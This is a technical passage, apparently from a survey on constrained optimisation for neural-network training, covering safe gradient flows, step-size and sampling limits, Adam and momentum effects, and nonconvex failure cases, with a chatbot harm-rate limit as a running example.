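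The method does not respond to a limit before reaching it, so a step can cross the limit. From x = 0.5, a step of size 0.1 moves x to 0.548, past the limit at 0.524. With the safe gradient flow and α = 1, the same step moves x only to 0.502. Muehlebach and Jordan accept such violations as part of the design, and Wang and Fazlyab cite the violations as the reason the method does not provide anytime feasibility.

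In continuous time, its paths approach the set of KKT points from any starting point, even in nonconvex problems, as long as a path exists and the extended version of MFCQ holds everywhere. For finite steps, Muehlebach and Jordan prove convergence to the solution when the feasible set is convex and the objective is strongly convex. A constant step size works if it is small enough and α is less than the strong convexity constant. Wang and Fazlyab add that the permitted step size depends on constants that are often hard to estimate.

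### A push that always outweighs the loss

All the corrections so far need the gradient of g. Van Baelen and Karsmakers (2022), in *Constraint Guided Gradient Descent*, replace it with a direction that the designer supplies. While every constraint holds, their method is ordinary gradient descent. When one fails, the update becomes

θ ← θ − η(∇f + 1.5·d·max(ε, ‖∇f‖)),

where d is a direction of length 1 that points away from the feasible set, and ε is a small positive number. The second term is at least one and a half times as long as the loss gradient, so the two cannot cancel, and ε keeps the push alive where the loss is flat.

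In the cosine problem, d is 1 at every infeasible point, since the feasible set lies to the left. At x = 1.0 the velocity is −0.421, and at π/2 it is −0.5. The method escapes from the point where the other corrections fail, because the designer has specified the direction. It is cruder near the solution, where the velocity jumps from 0.5 just inside the limit to −0.25 just outside, so with a fixed step size x keeps moving back and forth across the limit.

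Van Baelen and Karsmakers prove that, for a suitable sequence of step sizes, the method converges to the feasible set or its edge if d always follows the shortest path from the set to the current parameters. Finding this path through the weight space of a neural network with constraints on its outputs is itself a hard problem. They note that a rougher direction can also work, as in a one-parameter example where the feasible set is two separate intervals.

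They tested the method on two prediction tasks, each with 750 examples and four random initialisations. One was to forecast the next day's lowest and highest temperatures, with bounds on both and the requirement that the lowest not exceed the highest. The other was to predict a family's spending, which could not exceed its income.

| Constraints satisfied | No constraints in training | Penalty for violations | Constraint-guided |
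|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 74.9% | 99.5% | 99.96% |
| Family spending | 98.7% | 95.9% | 99.9% |

On the spending task, the method's mean squared error was 0.0017, compared with 0.0012 without constraints and 0.0066 with the penalty. The method satisfied the most constraints in both tasks but not all of them, even though Van Baelen and Karsmakers had set them as hard constraints.

### Training a physics network with a quadratic program

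*QP Based Constrained Optimization for Reliable PINN Training* (Williams, Leon and Scheinker, 2024) applies the one-constraint formula to a physics-informed network that estimates the unknown voltage of a capacitor plate from four noisy measurements of the field inside the capacitor. The usual training loss adds the measurement error to the error in the physical equations, so training may accept more error in the equations to fit the noise. Williams and colleagues instead minimised the physics error and required the measurement error to stay within the known noise level of 0.1 volts, so fitting the data more closely than that brought no benefit in training.

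The true voltage was 1. Here c is their name for α.

| | Ordinary sum of losses | Corrected, c = 1 | Corrected, c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated voltage | 1.035 | 0.996 | 0.966 |
| Average error of the field (volts) | 0.029 | 0.017 | 0.019 |

The correction reduced the error in the field by more than a third for both values of c. It improved the voltage estimate only for c = 1. For the other value, the two estimates, 0.966 and 1.035, were about equally far from the truth. The ordinary network weighted its losses equally, so a tuned coefficient might have done as well. Williams and colleagues report similar results with another set of four measurements. With 43 measurements, which leave less room for overfitting, the two approaches performed about equally well.

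The convergence theorem of Williams and colleagues assumes that there is one solution, that the objective has no other stationary point in the feasible set, and that the gradient of g does not vanish at or beyond the limit. They acknowledge that their network probably meets none of these conditions and that its feasible set may be disconnected. They therefore trained with the ordinary loss first, until the measurement error reached the limit after about 100 of the 40,000 passes, and then switched on the correction. The method also worked without this first stage, but training took longer. To avoid dividing by zero, they replace ‖∇g‖² with a small constant whenever it falls below that constant. This keeps the weight on ∇g finite, but when ∇g is zero the correction still adds nothing to the step, so in the cosine problem x would move away from the feasible set at π/2.

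## What finite steps, sampled data and optimisers do to the guarantee

Under the safe gradient flow, parameters that start in the feasible set stay there if they move continuously and exactly in the corrected direction, and if the gradients are exact. A training program instead moves the parameters in finite steps, estimates gradients from small batches of data, and passes them through an optimiser that changes their direction. Any one of these differences can take the model out of the feasible set.

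### Steps that leave along the tangent

In continuous time, a limit on the path's velocity is usually equivalent to a limit on its position. Muehlebach and Jordan point out that this equivalence fails for finite steps. Wang and Fazlyab illustrate the problem by minimising x₂ inside the unit disc, where the constraint function is g(x) = ‖x‖² − 1. At (1, 0), on the edge, plain descent has velocity (0, −1). The gradient of g there is (2, 0), so moving at this velocity does not change g to first order, and the correction leaves the velocity unchanged. But a step of size 0.1 ends outside the disc at (1, −0.1), where g = 0.01, and a step of size 0.01 still gives g = 0.0001. Any positive step from (1, 0) leaves the disc, because the step is straight and the edge curves away from it.

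The size of the overshoot depends on how quickly the gradient of g changes. Suppose that between any two points it changes by at most L times the distance between them. After the parameters have moved from θ to θ + sd, the slope of g along d is then at most ∇g(θ)·d + Ls‖d‖². Integrating this slope from s = 0 to s = η gives the curvature bound

g(θ + ηd) ≤ g(θ) + η∇g(θ)·d + Lη²‖d‖²/2.

For the disc, L is 2, and the bound gives the exact overshoot, 0.01. If d also satisfies the control barrier condition ∇g·d ≤ −αg, the bound becomes

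g(θ + ηd) ≤ (1 − αη)g(θ) + Lη²‖d‖²/2.

From a point strictly inside the feasible set, a small enough step keeps the next point feasible. With α = 1, a speed of 1 and a slack of 0.004, a step of η = 0.1 could take g to 0.0064, but a step of η = 0.05 keeps it at or below −0.0013. The argument requires αη ≤ 1, which is one reason a larger α leaves a narrower range of safe step sizes.

At the edge there is no slack, so the developer needs a safety margin. One way to add it is to apply the correction to g + m instead of g, for some positive m. Every step from a feasible point then ends at a feasible point if

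m ≥ Lη‖d‖²/(2α).

With α = 1 and speeds of at most 1, the disc needs a margin m of 0.1 for steps of 0.1, and 0.01 for steps of 0.01. The margin is larger than the overshoot of a single step because small overshoots can accumulate before the correction removes them. The margin also moves the path's final point, from x₂ = −1 to x₂ = −0.949 when m = 0.1.

Wang and Fazlyab avoid this displacement by making the margin depend on the speed. Their condition is

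∇g·d ≤ −αg − w‖d‖²,

with w positive. The curvature bound then guarantees feasibility for every step size up to the smaller of 1/α and 2w/L. With w = 0.1, the velocity at (1, 0) becomes (−0.050, −0.995), tilted slightly inwards. A step of 0.1 lands exactly on the edge, and a shorter one lands inside. The margin vanishes as the path slows to a stop, so the resting points are still the KKT points.

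L is rarely known, so their algorithm starts with a step size of 1 and shrinks it until the new point meets every constraint and lowers the objective enough. They prove that as long as w stays above some positive number, the search ends at a step size no smaller than a fixed positive bound. Without w, the search could shrink the step forever, as it would at (1, 0). *Majorization-minimization procedures and convergence of SQP methods for semi-algebraic and tame programs* (2014) analyses the older moving balls method, which instead replaces each constraint with its curvature bound and solves the resulting problem at every step. This method also keeps every point feasible, but the user has to supply L.

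These guarantees do not carry over directly to large networks. Networks with kinks have no finite L. The search by trial also needs the exact value of g at each trial point, but for most safety constraints the developer can only estimate it.

### Harm too rare to appear in a batch

Suppose a chatbot is allowed to give a harmful answer at most once in 10,000 prompts, and the current model is exactly at this limit. A single batch of 256 answers is too small to measure this rate accurately. About 97% of batches (0.9999²⁵⁶) contain no harmful answer, so their measured rate is zero. Most of the rest contain exactly one, so their measured rate is 0.39%, which is 39 times the limit.

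The constraint gradient is no easier to estimate. Reinforcement learning commonly weights the gradient of each answer's log-probability by the answer's harm, so a batch with no harmful answers gives a constraint gradient of zero. The correction then does nothing in about 97% of steps, and in most of the remaining steps it depends on a single harmful answer.

Noise also weakens the correction even when the gradient estimates are right on average. Suppose the model is on the constraint boundary, the true gradient of the constraint function g is (1, 0), and plain descent has velocity (1, 0). Correcting with the true gradient stops the motion. If a batch instead gives the estimate (1, 1), the corrected velocity is (0.5, −0.5), and if it gives (1, −1), the velocity is (0.5, 0.5). The two estimates average to the true gradient, yet g rises at half its uncorrected rate in both cases. With estimates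 of (1, 3) and (1, −3), it rises at 90% of that rate. This happens because the formula divides by the squared length of the estimated gradient, which noise makes too large on average.

A developer can show that a model is within the limit by collecting a long run of clean answers. If the true rate of harmful answers is p, then n answers are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1/10,000, this falls to 5% at n = 29,956, so about 30,000 clean answers bound the rate at 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. If one harmful answer appears, the developer needs about 47,000 answers in total for the same bound. Requiring 30,000 clean answers also rejects many acceptable models. A model with a true rate one tenth of the limit still has a 26% chance of giving at least one harmful answer.

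Anytime feasibility requires far more testing, because every step produces a new model. Suppose training takes 10,000 steps and the developer accepts a 5% chance that any unsafe version passes its test. Dividing that 5% equally among the steps allows each test an error probability of 1 in 200,000. Each step then needs about 122,000 clean answers, or about 1.2 billion over the whole run. For a controller that learns by trial and error, each sample may be a whole episode.

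Developers can reduce the noise in several ways, each with a cost:

- **Averaging over time.** A running average that keeps 99% of its old value at each step is about as precise as 199 separate batches, or 51,000 answers. At the limit, these contain about five harmful ones, so the typical error is still 44%. The data are also about 99 steps old on average. The correction then lags behind the model, much as a Lagrange multiplier does.
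- **Larger constraint batches.** The constraint can have its own, larger batch. The relative error falls with the square root of the number of harmful answers, so an error of 10% takes about 100 of them, which means a million answers at this rate.
- **Importance sampling.** The developer samples risky prompts more often than users send them, and gives each a smaller weight to compensate. Suppose all the harm comes from 1% of prompts, where the model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time. If these prompts fill half of each batch, 72% of batches contain a harmful answer, compared with less than 3% before.
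- **Conservative estimates.** The correction uses an upper bound on harm instead of the measured value, similar to LB-SGD's cautious estimate of the slack. However, 256 clean answers support an upper bound of only 1.2%, more than 100 times the limit. With batches this small, every model counts as infeasible.

Importance sampling saves the most, but it relies on knowing which prompts are likely to produce harm. If risky prompts make up 1% of all prompts, about 300 harmless answers to them are enough to bound their harm rate at 1%, and so their contribution to overall harm at 1 in 10,000. Those answers give no information about the other 99% of prompts. A harmful answer from that larger group has 99 times the weight of one from the risky group, so it raises the estimate sharply.

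A rule that must hold in every case raises a different sampling problem, because the program can often evaluate the constraint exactly for a single case. *A stochastic moving ball approximation method for smooth convex constrained minimization* (2024) applies the curvature bound to sampled constraints of this kind when they are convex. An average or rate estimated from a sample is still noisy even if every individual score is correct. Wang and Fazlyab mention a robust safe gradient flow for reinforcement learning that adds a quadratic term to allow for both estimation errors and finite steps. Its step sizes are set in advance, either to satisfy a bound that depends on L or to shrink on a schedule.

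### Adam can undo a correction

Adam divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. This scales each parameter differently, so it may undo a correction made before the division. Suppose the gradient of the constraint function g is (1, 1) and the corrected direction is (1, −1). Their dot product is zero, so moving in that direction leaves g unchanged to first order. If Adam halves the second coordinate, the step becomes (1, −0.5) and g rises at a rate of 0.5.

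*UP-MOPD* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such mismatches occur while a four-billion-parameter language model learns from two teacher models, one medical and one general. Its constraints require that no step raise the loss in either field to first order, so they concern performance, not harm. Over 1,391 steps, a check on the gradient and a check on Adam's proposed step disagreed 9.99% of the time. In 1.65% of steps the gradient passed but Adam's step failed, and in 8.34% the gradient failed but Adam's step passed. Correcting the gradient would therefore have interfered needlessly more often than it missed a violation, but for a hard constraint the missed violations are what matter.

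The direct remedy is to correct the step after Adam computes it. In the example, the excess rate is 0.5 and the squared length of the constraint gradient is 2, so the weight is 0.25 and the corrected step is (0.75, −0.75), which again leaves g unchanged. Zhu and colleagues let Adam update its running averages with the original gradient, then subtract the smallest correction that makes its step meet all the constraints. *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (2026) compares corrections before and after Adam in continual fine-tuning, where a model learns new material without losing old abilities. The placement also affects later steps, because Adam's running averages include only corrections made before Adam computes the step.

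In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, correcting the step gave an average score of 60.03 over eight benchmarks, compared with 59.00 for correcting the gradient, 59.15 for rejecting every violating step and 59.13 for no correction. At the checkpoint they tested for significance, none of the eight differences from uncorrected training was significant after they allowed for multiple comparisons. Among the 645 rejected steps, the median correction needed to make a step acceptable was only 1.77% of the step's length, and the corrected steps kept a median of 96% of the predicted improvement in the medical loss.

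Correcting the step after Adam has computed it can, however, stop training at a point that is not a KKT point. Suppose the loss gradient is steadily (−1, −2), the gradient of the constraint g is (1, 1), and the model is at the edge of the permitted region. Adam divides each coordinate of the loss gradient by its usual size, so its step is in the direction (1, 1). The closest permitted step is zero, so training stops, even though moving in the direction (−1, 1) would lower the loss without changing g.

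Measuring distance in Adam's own scale solves this problem. Let D be the diagonal matrix of Adam's scales, so that its step is −D∇f. If ξ₀ is the proposed velocity, the correction becomes

ξ = ξ₀ − uD∇g, with u = max(0, (∇g·ξ₀ + αg)/(∇g·D∇g)).

In the example, the scales are 1 and 0.5, u is 4/3 and the step is (−1/3, 1/3), which moves along the edge and lowers the loss. The step is now zero only when D(∇f + u∇g) = 0. Because every scale is positive, this is equivalent to the KKT balance, ∇f + u∇g = 0.

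*Imposing Hard Constraints on Deep Networks* (2017) already proposed this idea as "Constrained Adam", which builds Adam's scales into the equations for the constrained step. *Adapt or Forget* (2026) uses the same kind of scaled distance to analyse Adam on convex feasible sets. Zhu and colleagues describe a version with a weighted distance but use ordinary distance in all their experiments.

If the constraint is a known formula, the program can instead correct the parameters after each step. Helcig and Alistarh (2026), in *Model Compression with Exact Budget Constraints via Riemannian Manifolds*, choose how strongly to compress each part of a model while keeping its expected total size fixed. They remove the part of the gradient that would change the size, take an Adam step, then use a binary search to restore the exact size. On synthetic problems the remaining error was below 10⁻⁸, while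 Lagrangian methods had errors of around 0.1. The search works because adjusting one number raises or lowers the expected size predictably, but nobody has such a control for a chatbot's rate of harm.

Computers store parameters with limited precision, so rounding can also undo a correction. Zhu and colleagues recheck the constraints on the rounded step and attempt up to two repairs. If both fail, they leave the parameters unchanged. This always satisfies their constraints, which only forbid an increase, but it would not bring a model that already violates a limit back within it.

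### Momentum and braking distance

Momentum adds part of the previous step to the current one, so a model can keep moving towards a limit after the correction has removed that motion from the new gradient. If each step retains 90% of the previous one and the new gradients add nothing, the steps that follow add up to nine times the current one. A model that reaches the limit with a step of 0.01 could therefore move another 0.09. Zhu and colleagues correct the step after momentum has been added, so their check includes it. Another option is to start slowing the model earlier.

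Gao and Martínez (2026), in *Accelerated Safe Gradient Flow*, published in October, take this approach. With momentum, the method chooses the acceleration a, and the velocity v follows from it. They first limit the velocity by the usual condition, ∇g·v ≤ −c₁g, with c₁ in place of α. A second condition limits how quickly the room left under the first may shrink:

∇g·a + v·(∇²g)v + (c₁ + c₂)∇g·v + c₁c₂g ≤ 0.

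Here ∇²g is the matrix of second derivatives of g, and c₂ is another positive number. The method changes the acceleration as little as possible to satisfy this inequality.

For a limit of x ≤ 1 with c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 10, a point at x = 0.9 may approach the limit at a speed of at most 0.1. At that speed, it must slow down at a rate of at least 0.1. At a speed of 0.05, it may still accelerate at up to 0.45. The starting position must therefore be feasible and the starting velocity must also satisfy the first condition, which it always does if the point starts at rest.

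Gao and Martínez prove that the path stays feasible and, with suitable values of c₁ and c₂, converges at the same rate as the unconstrained accelerated method. Plain gradient flow converges at a rate proportional to 1/κ and the accelerated flow at a rate proportional to 1/√κ, where κ is the ratio of the upper bound on the objective's curvature to the lower bound. For κ = 100, these factors are 0.01 and 0.1. Their method also converged faster than the ordinary safe gradient flow in a two-parameter simulation with this κ.

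The theory covers only strongly convex objectives with convex feasible sets, which excludes neural network training. It also assumes continuous time and exact derivatives, so it does not solve the problems of finite steps and sampled data. The ∇²g term makes the method more than first-order, although a program can compute the effect of this matrix along v without storing it.

### Memory and computing time

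A correction needs a separate gradient for each constraint, so each constraint adds one backward pass, the computation that produces a gradient, and the memory to store the result. For a model with 70 billion parameters, one gradient takes 140 gigabytes at two bytes per number, or 280 at four. A common setup for Adam uses about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1,120 gigabytes, to hold the weights, the gradient, a more precise copy of the weights and the two running averages. One constraint gradient at two bytes per number adds 12.5% to this. Ten add 1,400 gigabytes, which more than doubles the total. Correcting after Adam also requires storing the old parameters or the proposed step, which adds one more number per parameter. These figures exclude the memory for the network's intermediate values.

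Constraint gradients take much less memory if fine-tuning changes only a small part of the model, because they cover only the parameters that change. With 1% of the parameters trainable, each constraint gradient takes 1.4 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

The quadratic program takes little compute by comparison, and its size does not depend on the number of parameters. It needs the products between all pairs of constraint gradients (55 distinct numbers for ten constraints) and the product of each gradient with the proposed step. If the parameters are spread over many machines, each machine can compute its share of these products and exchange only the totals. Zhu and colleagues solve the program by trying every combination of active constraints, which is easy for two or three constraints. Ten would give 1,024 combinations, and for much larger numbers of constraints they suggest a general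 solver.

In their medical experiment, the average time per step rose from 66.6 to 94.8 seconds, a factor of 1.42. The time spent on gradients and parameter updates more than tripled, from 11.6 to 39.7 seconds, but the total rose by a smaller factor because generating answers took up much of each step. Rejecting violating steps, which needs the same separate gradients but no projection, took 92.6 seconds per step, so almost all the extra time came from the gradients.

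With many constraints, Wang and Fazlyab include only those whose slack is below a chosen threshold, and shorten the step if it would violate any of the others. They prove that this keeps the model feasible and preserves the convergence rate. The method saves backward passes but still requires the value of every constraint. For a rare harm, estimating that value can take more computation than everything else, since one test with 30,000 generated answers uses about as many samples as 117 training steps with batches of 256.

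## Why first-order methods can fail on nonconvex constraints

Nonconvex constraints can make first-order methods fail even when every gradient is exact and every step is tiny. Training can stop outside the feasible set although feasible models exist, or inside it at a poor model. Larger batches, shorter steps and more memory don't rule out these failures, though they do reduce the errors from finite steps, sampled data and optimisers such as Adam.

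### Finding a feasible point is NP-hard

The partition problem asks for a way to split a list of positive whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. For 1, 2 and 3, the groups are {1, 2} and {3}. To write the problem as a constraint, give each number aᵢ a variable xᵢ, which should be 1 in one group and −1 in the other, and let

g(x) = Σᵢ(xᵢ² − 1)² + (Σᵢ aᵢxᵢ)².

Neither term can be negative, so g(x) ≤ 0 holds only if every xᵢ is 1 or −1 and the two sums are equal. An algorithm that always found a feasible point when one exists would therefore solve every partition problem. No known algorithm does that in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe none can. Finding a feasible point for general nonconvex constraints is at least as hard as the partition problem, so it is NP-hard.

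This constraint is degenerate when its limit is zero, like x² ≤ 0, but finding a feasible point remains hard without the degeneracy. If the numbers add up to A, any positive limit below 1/(1 + A)² still admits only points whose coordinates are so close to 1 or −1 that rounding them gives an exact split. The feasible set then consists of small rounded regions, one around each solution, and MFCQ holds at every point in them. A constraint qualification that holds on the feasible set helps a method only once it is close to that set.

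NP-hardness concerns the hardest cases in a family of problems, so any theorem showing that gradient descent quickly reaches the feasible set must assume something that excludes them. But it does not show that a limit on a particular chatbot's harm is hard to meet. Developers routinely train large networks even though finding the global minimum of a nonconvex function is also intractable in general, as *Quadratically Regularized Subgradient Methods for Weakly Convex Optimization with Weakly Convex Constraints* (2019) points out.

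Success with ordinary nonconvex losses is only limited evidence that gradient descent can satisfy nonconvex constraints. An ordinary loss has no threshold to meet, so training succeeds if it reaches a fairly low local minimum. With a constraint g ≤ 0, training fails if it stops at a local minimum of g where g is still positive. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) similarly notes that gradient descent can sometimes come close to minimising a nonconvex loss but does not guarantee feasibility.

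### A trap in one dimension

Consider the problem

minimise (x − 2)² subject to g(x) = (x² − 1)² + 0.3x − 0.1 ≤ 0.

The feasible set is the interval from −1.304 to −0.672. The solution is its right-hand end, where the multiplier is 3.01. To the right of the interval, g rises to a local maximum of 0.91 at x = 0.075, then falls to a local minimum of 0.194 at x = 0.960, which is still infeasible.

Suppose training starts at x = 1.5, where g is 1.91. Even if the program ignores the objective and only descends on g, a small step size such as 0.1 takes it to x = 0.960, where it stops because the slope is zero. Nothing about g near that point indicates that there are feasible points beyond the hump. A step size of 0.2 happens to work because the first step lands beyond the hump, at −0.06, and four more reach the feasible set.

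Under gradient descent-ascent, the multiplier λ rises in every round because g is never below 0.194 on this side of the hump. For a given λ, x settles where the slope of the objective cancels λ times the slope of g, which is at 0.988 for λ = 10 and 0.963 for λ = 100. So λ grows without limit while x approaches 0.960. The augmented Lagrangian and PI control change only the weight on the slope of g, which makes no difference where that slope is zero. If the model's step size stays at 0.01, x can no longer settle once λ passes about 28, and a large step may then carry it over the hump by accident.

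A logarithmic barrier is undefined at x = 1.5, and the usual preliminary stage, which minimises the violation, ends at x = 0.960 like any other descent on g. The extended barrier of Kervadec and colleagues is defined everywhere, but with μ = 0.01 its weight outside the feasible set is fixed at 100, so x settles at 0.963.

The safe gradient flow with α = 1 does better at first. At x = 1.5 the objective alone would move x to the right at speed 1, but the correction makes it move left at speed 0.245. The violation then shrinks exponentially for 2.29 units of time, until x reaches 0.960. The required speed grows without bound as x approaches this point, where no velocity satisfies the condition. Just to the left of it, the slope of g is negative, so the correction pushes x back to the right. Gong and colleagues' cap on the correction keeps the speed finite, but x still ends up hovering around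 0.960. Of the corrections described earlier, only that of Van Baelen and Karsmakers gets x over the hump, because the designer specifies the direction of the feasible set.

Starting from a feasible point changes most of these results. From x = −1, the safe gradient flow reaches the solution at −0.672, and a barrier method with μ = 0.01 and careful steps ends at −0.673. Plain descent-ascent can still fail. With λ starting at zero and step sizes of 0.01 for x and 0.3 for λ, x leaves the feasible set after six steps, crosses the hump before λ is large enough to turn it back, and ends in the trap. If the step size for λ is 3 instead, x turns back near −0.51 and settles at the solution.

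### Feasible sets in separate pieces

If the developer relaxes the limit to g(x) ≤ 0.3, the feasible set has two pieces, one in each valley, from −1.379 to −0.507 and from 0.767 to 1.119. Suppose the objective is (x + 1)², which is lowest at x = −1, and training starts at x = 1.

A path that never leaves the feasible set has to stop at 0.767, where the objective is 3.12, although the other piece of the set contains a point where the objective is zero. Forward invariance, the property that makes barriers and corrected flows attractive for safety, keeps the path from reaching that better solution. The end point is a true local minimum with a positive multiplier, and MFCQ holds there, so no local test reveals that a better solution exists.

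Plain descent-ascent with a small enough dual step size crosses the gap and reaches −1 because λ responds too slowly to stop x at the edge. The same slow response made it leave the feasible region where it started in the previous problem. Crossing the gap helps only if the intermediate models do not have to meet the limit.

### Gradients that vanish or cancel

Zhu and Li (2026), in *Nonconvex Composite Functional Constraints via First-Order Augmented Lagrangian Methods under Local Regularity*, describe a planning problem in which two polluting facilities must be placed in a unit square, at least half a unit apart and as far as possible from the surrounding communities. If both start at the centre, the separation constraint is violated as much as possible, yet its gradient is zero, because a small move changes the squared distance between them only to second order. The Mangasarian–Fromovitz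 constraint qualification (MFCQ) nevertheless holds at every feasible layout.

When the facilities coincide, the violation is at a maximum, so any small random displacement gets them moving. At x = 0.960 in the trap, the violation is at a local minimum, so a small displacement dies away. Ordinary training noise can therefore fix the first problem but not the second.

Multipliers can also grow without bound even when an optimal solution exists. Minimising x subject to x² ≤ δ gives x = −√δ with a multiplier of 1/(2√δ), which is 5 for δ = 0.01 and 500 for δ = 0.000001. At δ = 0 the solution is x = 0, and no multiplier exists there. Nearby points still come close to satisfying the KKT conditions. At x = −0.005, for example, a multiplier of 100 makes the gradient of the Lagrangian exactly zero, and the constraint is violated by only 0.000025.

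De Marchi and Themelis use a definition that covers such cases. A point is asymptotically KKT if a sequence of points converges to it while their errors in the KKT conditions shrink to zero, even if their multipliers are unbounded. Every local minimum has this property, with or without a constraint qualification. If the multipliers have a bounded subsequence, the limit is an ordinary KKT point. A developer who sees a multiplier keep growing should therefore also check g. If the violation is shrinking to zero, training may be approaching a degenerate solution, but if it levels off above zero, that suggests a trap or an infeasible problem.

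When constraint gradients cancel each other, a weaker condition than KKT still holds. A feasible point is a Fritz John point if there are weights, none negative and adding up to 1, such that

γ₀∇f + Σᵢγᵢ∇gᵢ = 0,

with γᵢ = 0 for every inactive constraint. If γ₀ is positive, dividing by it gives the KKT balance. If γ₀ is zero, the objective drops out. The chatbot that is exactly at its limits on both harmful help and needless refusals, with opposing gradients, is a Fritz John point however unhelpful it is. Jia and Grimmer (2022), in *First-Order Methods for Nonsmooth Nonconvex Functional Constrained Optimization with or without Slater Points*, regard this as an undesirable but sensible place for a first-order method to stop, because the gradients show no direction that improves feasibility.

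Jia and Grimmer also show how easily the problem arises. One popular way to keep a model sparse is to limit the sum of a function called SCAD over all its parameters. SCAD rises from zero and stays at 3 once a parameter exceeds 2 in size, so a limit of 3k allows at most k large parameters. Suppose exactly k parameters are large and the rest are zero. The sum is then at its limit, small changes to the large parameters don't affect it, and any change to the others raises it. No small change brings the sum below its limit, so MFCQ fails. Such multiples of three are the natural limits for anyone who wants at most k large parameters. In experiments with 30 random problems and limits between 60 and 120, the multipliers diverged in about 5% to 10% of runs at those multiples.

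### KKT points that are not solutions

Even where multipliers exist, the KKT conditions involve only first derivatives, so a point can satisfy them without being a local minimum. Consider minimising x₁² − x₂² inside the unit disc. The solutions are (0, 1) and (0, −1), where the objective is −1. The origin is also a KKT point, with a multiplier of zero, even though the objective decreases from there in both x₂ directions. A gradient descent path from (0.5, 0) converges to the origin, while one from (0.5, 0.001) eventually moves away from it. An approximate test that accepts gradients of length up to 0.001 would also accept every point within 0.0005 of the origin.

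Noise usually pushes a path away from a saddle point like this one, or from the maximum at x = 0 in the cosine problem, but not from a poor local minimum such as x = 0.767 in the problem with two feasible pieces.

*Barrier Algorithms for Constrained Non-Convex Optimization* (Dvurechensky and Staudigl, 2024) gives an algorithm whose final points also satisfy a curvature condition, which rules out saddle points with clearly negative curvature. The algorithm uses second derivatives, so it is not a first-order method, and it applies only to convex feasible sets.

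### The duality gap

Another approach finds the global minimum of the Lagrangian before each update of the multiplier, instead of taking small downhill steps. Let d(λ) be the lowest value of f + λg over all parameters. This value never exceeds the best feasible objective, because λg is zero or negative at the constrained solution. The largest value of d is therefore a lower bound on that objective, and the difference between the two is the duality gap. A convex problem has no gap if some point strictly satisfies every constraint. The cosine problem has a gap of 0.866 − 0.5 = 0.366.

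In the trap problem, d(λ) is largest at λ = 40/3, where the −4x in the objective cancels the 0.3λx in the constraint term. The Lagrangian is then symmetric, with equal minima at x = 0.981 and x = −0.981. Its value there is 3.65 and the best feasible objective is 7.14, so the duality gap is 3.49. The constraint function is 0.196 at x = 0.981, which is infeasible, and −0.393 at x = −0.981, which is feasible but leaves more slack than necessary. When λ is slightly below 40/3, the minimiser is the infeasible point and λ rises. When λ is slightly above 40/3, the minimiser is the feasible point and λ falls by twice as much. The method therefore spends about two thirds of its rounds at the infeasible point and never reaches the solution.

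Similar swings occur in machine learning. Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, tracked a model with several fairness constraints after its training accuracy had settled. Each constraint but one was violated in 30% to 45% of the iterations, and at least one was violated in 85% of them. Stopping training at an arbitrary iteration would probably have produced an infeasible model.

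### What can be proved

Convergence theorems for constrained problems are consistent with NP-hardness because each assumes something that excludes the hard cases. Most bound the work needed to reach a point where the KKT conditions hold to within ε. Halving ε takes 4 times the work at a rate of ε⁻², 16 times at ε⁻⁴ and 64 times at ε⁻⁶. The theorems define this error differently, so their rates are only roughly comparable.

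Convex feasible sets are the easiest case, but limits on a network's behaviour rarely produce them. Dvurechensky and Staudigl's first-order barrier method minimizes a nonconvex objective over a convex set with linear equality constraints. It takes on the order of ε⁻² iterations, the same as gradient descent without constraints. It has to start well inside the set, but finding such a point is a convex problem. For linear constraints and a nonsmooth objective, *A Near-optimal Method for Linearly Constrained Composite Non-convex Non-smooth Problems* (2025) gives a method within a logarithmic factor of the best possible rate.

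For smooth nonconvex constraints, Jia and Grimmer credit Cartis, Gould and Toint with a rate of ε⁻² as well, but without a constraint qualification the method may reach only an approximate Fritz John point. They also mention algorithms by Birgin and colleagues that may stop at an infeasible point where the violation has no downhill direction, such as x = 0.960.

Jia and Grimmer's own method handles constraints with kinks, provided that they are weakly convex. This means that adding a large enough multiple of ‖x‖² makes them convex, or in other words that their downward curvature is bounded. The trap's constraint qualifies, because its second derivative, 12x² − 4, is never below −4. Each round adds a quadratic to both functions and solves the resulting convex problem:

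minimise f(x) + (r/2)‖x − xₖ‖² subject to g(x) + (r/2)‖x − xₖ‖² ≤ 0.

The added term is never negative, so any x that satisfies the stricter constraint also satisfies the original one. In the trap problem with r = 5, starting at x = −1 and solving the convex problems exactly gives −0.758, −0.680 and −0.672. Starting at x = 1.5, the first convex problem has no solution.

An inner loop solves each convex problem approximately with the switching subgradient method. From a feasible start, the total work is on the order of ε⁻⁴, and the models stay feasible until the method reaches its target. An earlier method by Boob and colleagues needed work on the order of ε⁻⁶ to stay feasible. Without any constraint qualification, Jia and Grimmer's method reaches an approximate Fritz John point. To reach a KKT point, they assume a strong form of MFCQ, in which some direction lowers every active constraint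 at a rate of at least σ. When σ is small, the bound on the work grows roughly as the cube of 1/σ, so the guarantee can be useless even when the assumption holds.

Zhu and Li need MFCQ only near the feasible set, which lets them cover the two facilities. Their method is an augmented Lagrangian with coefficient ρ, and they prove that the violation exceeds δ in at most a fraction

6Δ/(ρδ²)

of the rounds, where Δ is how far the starting objective lies above its lowest possible value. With Δ = 1, ρ = 6,000 and δ = 0.1, that is at most 10% of the rounds. The proof requires a feasible start. From an infeasible one, the penalty would raise the starting value in proportion to ρ, and increasing ρ would no longer shrink the fraction.

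The trap shows why a large penalty coefficient protects a run that starts at a feasible point. The objective is 9 at x = −1. Adding the penalty (ρ/2)·max(0, g)² with ρ of at least 13 raises the hump above 9, so a path from there that never increases the sum cannot cross the hump.

Zhu and Li guarantee that after K rounds, at least one model has a KKT error on the order of K^(−1/3), or K^(−1/2) under extra assumptions that include a version of LICQ. These rates are in terms of the number of rounds, and each round requires an exact solution to a convex problem as large as the model.

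### When the constraint is noisy

All of these results use exact constraint values. Bosák and colleagues write that no general method exists for constraints that are nonconvex, have kinks and are known only from samples, which is the usual situation in deep learning. Several preprints from 2026 cover parts of it:

- *Constrained Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization with One Projection* (2026) samples the objective but uses exact values of a single smooth constraint. It allows infeasible models during training, in exchange for a condition on the slope of the constraint everywhere and one final projection onto the feasible set. Nobody knows how to project a language model onto the set of harmless ones.
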